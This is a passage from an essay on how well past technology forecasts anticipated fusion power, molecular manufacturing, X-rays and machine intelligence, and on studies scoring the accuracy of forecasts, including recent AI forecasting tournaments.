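Fusion power had a natural example at least as convincing as birds were for flight. Eddington's 1920 argument gave physicists good reason to think that the Sun ran on fusion, and in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. A power station has to release the same kind of energy slowly. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that somebody would find a way to do this within two decades. By 2026 no fusion power station was supplying electricity to a grid.

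The Sun is a poor guide to how difficult it is to build a fusion reactor. Its gravity holds the hot gas together for billions of years, so its reactions can be extremely slow. Even at the centre, a cubic metre produces only about 280 watts, less than the same volume of human bodies. A reactor can't rely on gravity to hold its fuel together, and it must produce far more power per cubic metre. Designers therefore use heavier forms of hydrogen, which fuse more easily, and heat them to more than 100 million degrees, several times the temperature at the Sun's centre.

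In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how dense the gas in a fusion reactor must be, and how long it must keep its heat, for fusion to make up for the losses at a given temperature. This gave researchers a target, but they could not yet calculate from theory alone how fast heat would leak out through turbulence, just as physicists in 1940 could not calculate the fission cross section. The heat turned out to leak much faster than fusion researchers had hoped.

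Fusion research also lacked money. A 1976 US government plan set out several possible budgets. The largest would have led to a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and the smallest would never have produced one. The government spent much less than the larger budgets required, so lack of money was as much to blame as physics for the missed early dates. Fusion researchers could not make up for delays by spending more, as the Manhattan Project could.

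Progress toward fusion power has been real but slow. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The managers of ITER, a large international experiment in France, originally planned to start it in 2016, but in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034.

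### Exploratory engineering

Tsiolkovsky's calculations are a model for what the American engineer K. Eric Drexler calls exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010) explains that an exploratory engineer designs something to learn what a future factory could make, rather than to manufacture it as an ordinary engineer would.

Drexler's 2013 book, quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, gives three rules: to explore systems that current tools can't build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer. Drexler's example is the rocket. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), nobody in the early twentieth century had the metalworking or expertise to build a large space vehicle. But people understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium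 structure, so engineers who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

In *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) describes a method that starts from mature, well-tested physics and uses simple designs with generous safety margins. A part that would work even if its material were half as strong as expected may be a bad product, because a competitor will sell a lighter one, but it is good evidence that the machine is possible. Szabo excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and accurate long-range weather forecasts, because they would need new science. He insists that the method shows only what people can build, not what they will build.

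In principle, this is a careful way to make predictions. One sound design is enough to show that a machine is possible, but failing to find one proves very little. The second rule is the hardest to follow, because generous margins help only if the designer knows roughly how wrong the numbers could be. One poor number was enough to spoil Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass.

Drexler has usually refused to give dates. When Senator Al Gore asked him at a 1992 hearing what to expect by 2010, he answered that he could calculate how molecular machines would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. In a talk about two decades later, reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*, he still called the time required "unknown". But Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, wrote that the powerful abilities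 he foresaw might come sooner than most people would expect. Calculations of the machines' performance could not support that claim.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the hardest test of the method. Drexler proposed that tiny machines could build products by guiding reactive molecules to exact positions, and he popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He told Open Philanthropy (2015) that his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, was the more conservative argument. It describes machines that position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, carry out a million operations a second and together assemble a kilogram of material in under three hours.

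Living cells are the natural example, since they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order. The physicist Richard Jones accepts in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that cells prove machines can work at this scale. But a cell's machinery is soft and works in water, while Drexler's would be stiff and work in a vacuum. Cells are therefore much better evidence for molecular machines in general than for the kind Drexler proposed.

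Assembly must be very accurate because the products contain so many atoms. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), a very good chemical process gets about one reaction in 100 wrong, and a ribosome about one in 10,000. A useful assembler would need an error rate below one in a billion. A robot arm of four million atoms, placed one at a time, would contain about 400 mistakes at a ribosome's error rate. At one in a billion, more than 99% of the arms would be perfect. Cells copy DNA about that accurately, but only with extensive error correction.

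The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, became the best-known critic. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical "nanobots" were "simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes this alongside his remark from the year before that scientists who say something is impossible are "probably wrong". Smalley argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they were holding.

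The two men argued in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines, like enzymes, would work without them. They would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no separate control because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the known ones depend on water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

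Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, so the machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want, and he thought the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "very, very short".

Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's last objection was stronger, because finding the number of reliable reactions takes detailed calculation and experiment, and general physical principles don't settle it. Drexler compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and on chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The second comparison is closer than he may have intended, because the chain-reaction theorists, like Drexler, still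 lacked some of the numbers they needed, whereas Tsiolkovsky had measured the heat of his fuel.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress requested from the US National Research Council, found that letting molecules assemble themselves was already a practical way to make materials and simple devices, but that complex products would need some way of correcting errors. It concluded that people could calculate in theory the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of factories of Drexler's kind, but could not reliably predict what anyone would eventually achieve. Drexler welcomed the review as an informed judgement at last, though it supported only testing the idea by experiment.

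Few people did the experiments. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thought the book's mathematics held up well enough to be interesting but found only a handful of relevant physical results. In one, from 2003, Japanese researchers used the tip of a microscope to pick up single silicon atoms mechanically and put them back, which already counted against the claim that atoms would always stick to the tool. Soft Machines reports that the physicist Philip Moriarty examined one detailed proposal for building with diamond and found that its tool tips probably wouldn't grow in the shape the design required.

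Much stronger evidence came in May 2026 from *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* explains that the company's researchers removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms from a surface, placed carbon fragments at chosen sites and joined carbon to carbon by repeated mechanical operations. According to Future Timeline (2026), the tool holds a pair of carbon atoms as part of its own structure. The pair bonds to the surface, and its link to the tool breaks as the tool pulls away. The 1997 article in MIT Technology Review had described a tool for placing carbon pairs on diamond in much this way.

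These results refute the argument that a mechanical tool must be too sticky to release carbon where a designer wants it. The length of Smalley's list is still unknown, because the researchers have demonstrated only a few kinds of reaction. Speed is a separate problem. At one operation a minute, placing the four million atoms of that robot arm would take more than seven years, compared with four seconds at the rate Drexler calculated.

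Robin Hanson, an economist who admires *Nanosystems*, rightly argued in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* that Drexler's physics is equally compatible with a sudden breakthrough and with centuries of steady improvement. He estimated that in the 27 years since 1986 people had come 10% to 30% of the way, and that one to three centuries remained, though he admitted that his percentages were only guesses.

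### Inventions nobody foresaw

In November 1895 the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a glass tube when he noticed a chemically coated screen glowing nearby. He had wrapped the tube in black card, so ordinary light could not have caused the glow. Within weeks he had photographed the bones in his wife's hand, and doctors were soon using X-rays to find fractures and bullets.

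In 1894, the year before X-rays were discovered, anyone could have understood the wish to see inside a living body without cutting it open. Unlike the people in MacIntyre's story of the wheel, forecasters had the words to describe the invention, but they had no physical law or example in nature on which to base a prediction. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, published in 1865, allowed for waves far shorter than those of light, but it gave no obvious reason to expect that a laboratory tube would produce them or that they would pass through flesh and stop at bone.

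The same theory was an excellent anchor for radio. It predicted electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz detected in 1888. In 1892 the British chemist William Crookes described telegraphy without wires or poles, a few years before Marconi demonstrated it. Maxwell's theory owed a good deal to an accident. *Building on What We Have Learned* (Shapere 1998) recounts how Luigi Galvani noticed in the 1780s that a frog's leg twitched when it touched two different metals. This led to the battery, and scientists who studied the battery's current eventually produced the theory. An unforeseen discovery can therefore provide the anchor for foreseeing later inventions.

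Some later inventions required entirely new physics. Shapere's example is quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Many electronic devices rely on tunnelling, which he calls "literally unthinkable before quantum mechanics". This example supports MacIntyre's argument better than the wheel does, because no inventor in 1890 could have described the mechanism in any terms.

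Steam engines came in the opposite order. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, 126 years later. In modern terms, no engine can turn more than a fraction

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

of its heat into work, where the temperatures are in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Early steam engines managed about 1% or less. Engineers before Carnot could see that their engines were wasteful, but could not tell how much better an engine could possibly be.

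Savery had some science to work from. His pump condensed steam to make a partial vacuum, and air pressure then pushed water up the pipe. People had known since the 1640s that air pressure can raise water only about 10 metres, so they could predict the limit on this part of the machine, but they had no physics for predicting its fuel use.

Shapere argues that science leads technology more often now than it did in Savery's time, because modern theories cover more phenomena in more detail. If so, forecasters today have far more anchors than in 1698. They still have to ask the right question, and before Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident, few people had any reason to ask about invisible rays.

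### The brain as an anchor for machine intelligence

The human brain is a natural example of intelligence in a physical object, and many people have taken it as evidence that a machine could be intelligent too. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's work. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most nervous tissue. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to do the retina's work, and multiplied by about 10,000 to get 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He projected the growth of computing power forward and expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

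If computing power doubles every 18 months, an error of a factor of ten in the size of the brain's task shifts Moravec's estimated date by only five years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in 2021 that this overlooks most of the uncertainty. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making machines think, and how much computing power that takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a curve for available computing power but almost nothing for the other two.

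Yudkowsky accepted the brain as good evidence that people will eventually build general artificial intelligence. He also argued that they could in principle do it with less computing than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a chip carries out billions of sequential steps in that time. On this view, even a perfect count of the brain's operations would be little help in estimating how many a skilled designer needs, and a poor designer might fail with a thousand times the brain's number.

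Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2002, and by 2017 a graphics card for about $700 could do the same. Neither produced human-level intelligence, so Yudkowsky was right that the hardware could not determine when it would arrive. By 2026, however, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and doing much of the work of professional programmers.

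Moravec's figure also covered only the computation needed to run a mind, not to produce one. At 10 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²¹ operations in its first twenty years. By Epoch AI's estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, more than 3,000 times as many, partly because its makers trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They had borrowed the idea of many simple connected units from the brain but used a different way of learning, much as aeroplane designers kept the wing and gave up flapping.

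The estimate still gave people in 1988 a reason to expect that computers might have enough power for intelligence within decades. A forecaster who knew only that the brain exists could not have chosen between decades and centuries. People could not use the estimate to tell whether the year would be 2010 or 2030, though most wanted that kind of answer.

These cases are useful for comparing which parts of a forecast each kind of anchor supported. They cannot give a success rate, because people remember famous inventions and the forecasts that came true. They also cannot show how often advances come abruptly, which requires a systematic count.

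| Case | Anchor | What people foresaw | What they missed or could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Conservation of momentum; measured heat of fuels | That rockets could reach orbit, the fuel required and the value of stages | The date; some details of staging |
| Aeroplanes | Birds | That heavier-than-air flight was possible; some ideas about control | Separate propulsion; how large a machine could fly; the date |
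| Fusion power | The Sun; measured masses of atoms | The energy available and the conditions a reactor must reach | How fast heat would leak out; the cost; the date |
| Molecular manufacturing | Living cells; known chemistry and physics | That tools could place carbon fragments at chosen sites | Still unknown: the range of reliable reactions, the speed, the cost and the date |
| Radio | Maxwell's theory | Electromagnetic waves, then wireless telegraphy | In 1865, any practical way to send and receive the waves |
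| X-rays | None that anyone recognized | Almost nothing | The rays themselves and their use in medicine |
| Steam engine | Air pressure | How high suction could raise water | The limit on efficiency, until 1824 |
| Machine intelligence | The human brain | That it was possible; roughly when computers would have the power Moravec thought necessary | The method, the cost of training and the date |

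## How often technology forecasts have been right

Arguments about whether to trust technology forecasts often rely on a few famous mistakes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, people have reason to doubt it but should not "bet our lives against it". Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2017, warning that advanced AI might arrive without a clear signal beforehand. Both cite Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, which Szilard answered almost at once with the idea of a chain reaction, and Fermi, who called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" less than four years before he ran the first reactor. They also cite Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 expected flight to take another fifty years and then flew in 1903.

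### What famous mistakes can prove

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with Ord's conclusion but thinks these examples support it less than they seem to. Several of his doubts come from Ord's own footnotes.

The only evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, in which he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Aird points out that Wright might have invented or embellished the remark, since it made his achievement more impressive. He might also have said it in frustration rather than as a forecast. This is plausible, because the glider the brothers tested that summer had produced much less lift than they had calculated. Even if Wright meant it, he said it once and in private, so it is poor evidence about experts' published forecasts.

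Fermi explained that by "remote" he meant ten percent. He may have been well calibrated, but nobody can check this from a single forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten events given a ten percent chance should occur. Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion. Aird also thought Rutherford's mistake was less surprising because his speech had provoked Szilard into proving him wrong.

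Aird's most important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose these cases because the experts had been wrong. Choosing cases in a way that is connected with the conclusion is called selection bias. If experts had published 10,000 forecasts about new technologies and only 1% were wrong, a writer looking for mistakes would still have 100 to choose from. The writer could therefore find four striking failures almost as easily if experts were nearly always right as if they were nearly always wrong.

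Several readers disagreed with him. One replied that the Rutherford story is worse if the speech provoked the discovery, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect. Aird partly conceded this. Another argued that people who hear an expert say "remote" are misled whether the expert is wrong or merely words the forecast badly. The reader added that a ten percent forecast, even from a well-calibrated forecaster, means Fermi lacked most of the information he needed to tell whether a chain reaction was possible. A third said that critics can find an excuse for almost any failed prediction, and doubted that these cases were any less clear than the average twentieth-century expert forecast.

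Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made the best reply, which was that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only about 100 technological advances as important as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such advances have been complete surprises. Aird agreed this was a good point about the most important technologies.

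The 2% figure should be treated with some care, since secrecy accounts for much of the public's surprise at the atomic bomb. But Ord's advice doesn't depend on a high error rate. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 2%, and a government could reasonably prepare for a dangerous technology that experts had dismissed if it saw even a small chance that they were wrong. Measuring how often experts are wrong requires collecting many forecasts without selecting for failures.

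### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject didn't help at all. The forecasters were worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves, as Wells had been.

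In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts with varied scientific backgrounds to judge all 100. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert scored each forecast from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for an absurd failure, with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for something that had not happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

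This rule is so strict that a forecast failed if seven experts gave it 2 and one gave it 3, because the average was 2.125. Many of the forecasts were also vague. The experts disagreed most about wordings such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new exercise machine might satisfy.

The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and several uses of lasers. They gave some of their worst ratings to two forecasts of human hibernation and one that people would use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Ground squirrels hibernate for months, but that was no evidence that doctors would learn to make people hibernate within 33 years.

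Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of the cases. It is unclear how high a probability they meant, but they described a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser reads this as odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. On that reading, they must have thought each innovation on the main list was more than 83% likely, yet fewer than half of them happened. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions are right 70% to 80% of the time.

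About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend. If so, much of their success came from the kind of gradual progress that is easiest to predict, and it is little evidence of whether they could have foreseen a breakthrough.

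### How the scoring rule changes the result

Two later studies of long-term forecasts reported hit rates of 14% and 76%. The difference comes largely from what each team counted as a hit.

The lower figure comes from a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team first checked 310 forecasts. In a 2012 extension, it collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast, including its subject and where it was published. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon (the number of years ahead being forecast) made a statistically significant difference to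 accuracy.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) explains the team's scoring rule, which counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 that a device would appear in 2010 was right if the device appeared between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38% to 39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did, even though the rule gave them a wider margin for error.

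A margin of 30 percent of the forecast's horizon can become very wide when the horizon is long. Wells predicted in 1914 that an atomic war would break out in 1956, 42 years later. His margin would be 12.6 years, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eleven years before his date, so he would count as right. Homi Bhabha's forecast of controlled fusion power within twenty years would have a margin of six years and would fail. The team avoided the most extreme cases by leaving out forecasts with horizons longer than twenty years.

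It also concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. That depends on what a random guess would be, which isn't obvious for a question such as when robots will drive lorries. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) did not find the team's model of random guessing convincing.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, obtained the much higher figure. They took 81 forecasts of military technology from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Most of the forecasts were for 2020. Ten senior Army scientists used public information to judge whether each technology existed, making 637 judgements in total. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

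A forecast earned full marks if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. A weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 that appeared in 2001 would therefore count as a success, whereas the Defense Department's team would have called it a failure because it came nineteen years early. The 76% figure mostly measures whether forecasters could tell what would be possible by a distant date, and the 14% figure measures whether they could name the date.

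Kott and Perconti's method has several other weaknesses. They removed phrases such as "it is possible" from the forecasts and treated each one as a plain claim that the technology would exist, so the study cannot test calibration. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing opinion and gave extra weight to people they thought knew the field best. Their list also includes a forecast that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft and a forecast that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, and at most one of these can be entirely right. The list contains a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. These four are among only nine forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets, the category with the lowest average score (0.50), so part of that low score reflects disagreement between the original forecasters.

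As in Albright's study, the forecasts about information did best. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and military command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If half marks count as a success, 36 of 38 forecasts in the first group succeeded and 30 of 43 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, although they could not tell why from their data. Three teams got the same result using different forecasts and rules, so it is probably real.

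### How hard the forecasts were

A hit rate is much easier to interpret next to a baseline, which is the score a simple method would have achieved on the same questions. Someone who predicts, for example, that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years will almost certainly be right, but deserves little credit.

Kott and Perconti mention a small study in which researchers in 1981 took 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur by 2011 and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions, or 72%, were right. Somebody tossing a coin for each would have about a 5% chance of getting at least thirteen right, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the 72% figure.

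Kahn and Wiener's forecasts have no such baseline, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred innovations. Muehlhauser found this problem in nearly all the long-range forecasts he examined. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and often nobody planned to check the results, so they had little reason to be careful. One forecast from 1964 said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. Checking a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 took some guesswork, because one of the two available sources counted people from the age of 15.

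Muehlhauser commissioned the Defense Department project's researchers to do a new study of long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too. He thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting come closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock asked precise questions and listed every possible answer. For example, he asked whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess would be right one time in three. But in the results he published in 2005, even the forecasts he called long-term were mostly for three to five years ahead.

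Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether forecasts about AI might deserve attention, so he asked Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he explains that he chose them because they were famous for their stories, whereas lists of great forecasters tend to contain people who got something important right. That reason applies less to Clarke, who was already well known for proposing communications satellites in 1945.

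Arb's researchers searched 475 files, covering about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. They scored each prediction for difficulty as well as accuracy. The easiest predictions stated something most people already knew, and the hardest could not be made by extending an existing trend. Among predictions for at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got about half right, including many that Karnofsky thought were far from obvious. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his successes were easy, such as predicting that nobody would travel through time.

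Karnofsky called the overall record mediocre but not hopeless, and thought people who spend longer weighing the evidence should do better. A reader of his post on LessWrong complained that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Sputnik reached orbit eight years later and the first astronaut twelve years later, so the complaint seems justified. The programmer Dan Luu scored forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found a much poorer record.

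| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| By Americans, 1890–1940 | Had come true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, 1967 | Eight experts' average rating was "a good prediction" or better | About 45% |
| Defense Department collection, up to 10 years ahead | Happened within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% |
| The same collection, 11 years or more ahead | Happened within 30% of the time horizon | 14% |
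| 81 military technologies, mostly for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use by the date; part marks allowed | 76% |
| Asimov and Clarke, 30 years or more ahead | Arb Research's judgement | About 50% each |
| Heinlein, 30 years or more ahead | Arb Research's judgement | About 35% |

### Whether, when and what nobody predicted

Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by consulting experts were the most likely to happen at some point, but that quantitative methods, such as extending measured trends, were best for predicting the date. An expert may know which research is promising but have little idea how fast funding will arrive, while a graph of falling costs shows the rate of progress only for something that people already make. The atomic scientists of 1941 only partly fit this pattern, because the Academy's date also proved right, with help from heavy government spending.

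Futurists have a reputation for expecting things too soon. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, gives the writer's impression that this is true and that futurists are much better at judging what is feasible than when it will arrive. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. The two sources may have covered different kinds of forecasters, and a futurist with a favourite invention has more reason to be optimistic than the writer of a government report.

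Forecasts of whether something will happen also look better than they are, because a forecast with no deadline can come true but can never clearly fail as long as the technology is physically possible. Human hibernation, for example, may still arrive in 2060. Albright's experts could mark such a forecast "not yet". That is fair to the forecasters, but a reader in 1967 could not have told it apart from a forecast that would come true within ten years.

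All these studies start from predictions, so they cannot count technologies that nobody predicted. A group of forecasters in 1894 could have been right about every invention they mentioned and still missed X-rays. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army that fails to foresee an enemy's weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. To count the omissions, someone would have to list important technologies without looking at the forecasts, then check whether anyone had predicted each one.

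### Simultaneous invention

Inventions made independently by two or more people are a different kind of evidence about predictability. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace thought of natural selection, and Adams and Le Verrier calculated the position of Neptune. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention depends on existing knowledge and tools as well as on the inventor's ability, so once the necessary parts exist, several able people are likely to put them together.

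If they were right, forecasters can ask whether the parts of an invention exist and whether enough people are looking for it, rather than predict what a particular genius will think of. This gives some support to forecasts made shortly before an invention, but it doesn't help with inventions whose parts nobody has discovered yet. For example, nobody could have expected two people to independently propose a neutron chain reaction before anyone had discovered the neutron.

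But the list has the same fault as the list of experts' mistakes. Ogburn and Thomas collected only the cases in which several people succeeded, so nobody can tell from their number how common such cases are. Some simultaneous inventions will also happen by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, that many people look for them independently, and that each discovery has one successful finder on average. The number of finders then follows a standard pattern called the Poisson distribution:

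- about 368 discoveries have no finder (1,000 × e⁻¹);
- another 368 have exactly one;
- the remaining 264 have two or more.

If finders were spread at random across the available discoveries, with an average of one each, people would miss over a third of the discoveries, even though more than 40% of those they made would have several independent discoverers. A long list of simultaneous inventions therefore doesn't prove that any one of them was inevitable. With an average of three finders, people would miss only about 5%, so a forecaster can be much more confident of a discovery when many capable people are working on the problem.

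The history of the chain reaction fits this fairly well. Szilard and Landau could each easily have missed the idea before fission was known, but at least three more physicists had it within about a week of the news. Anyone who knew of fission in January 1939 could safely have predicted that other physicists would have the idea, and Szilard worried that they would. But many capable people can miss a step, as German physicists apparently did with the small uranium-235 bomb.

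### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI avoid some of the problems with older collections, because the organisers wrote precise questions, asked for probabilities and planned from the start to check the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

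Both groups underestimated AI. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in the world. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. They also gave low probabilities to the results on three tests of language models:

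| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts' forecast on the Olympiad question alone may have been reasonable, as Fermi's ten percent may have been. The forecasts on all four questions together are harder to defend. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. The outcomes were not independent, since better language models raise scores on many kinds of tests. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four happening could not be higher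 than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

The superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

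Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

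The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster who always predicts more of the same will usually be right but will miss the occasional large change. Ord's argument was about those large changes, which an average score can hide. For example, missing the Olympiad result by predicting no change in AI's mathematical ability would have only slightly worsened a forecaster's average score across 38 questions.

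The institute also surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. One question asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could manage 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

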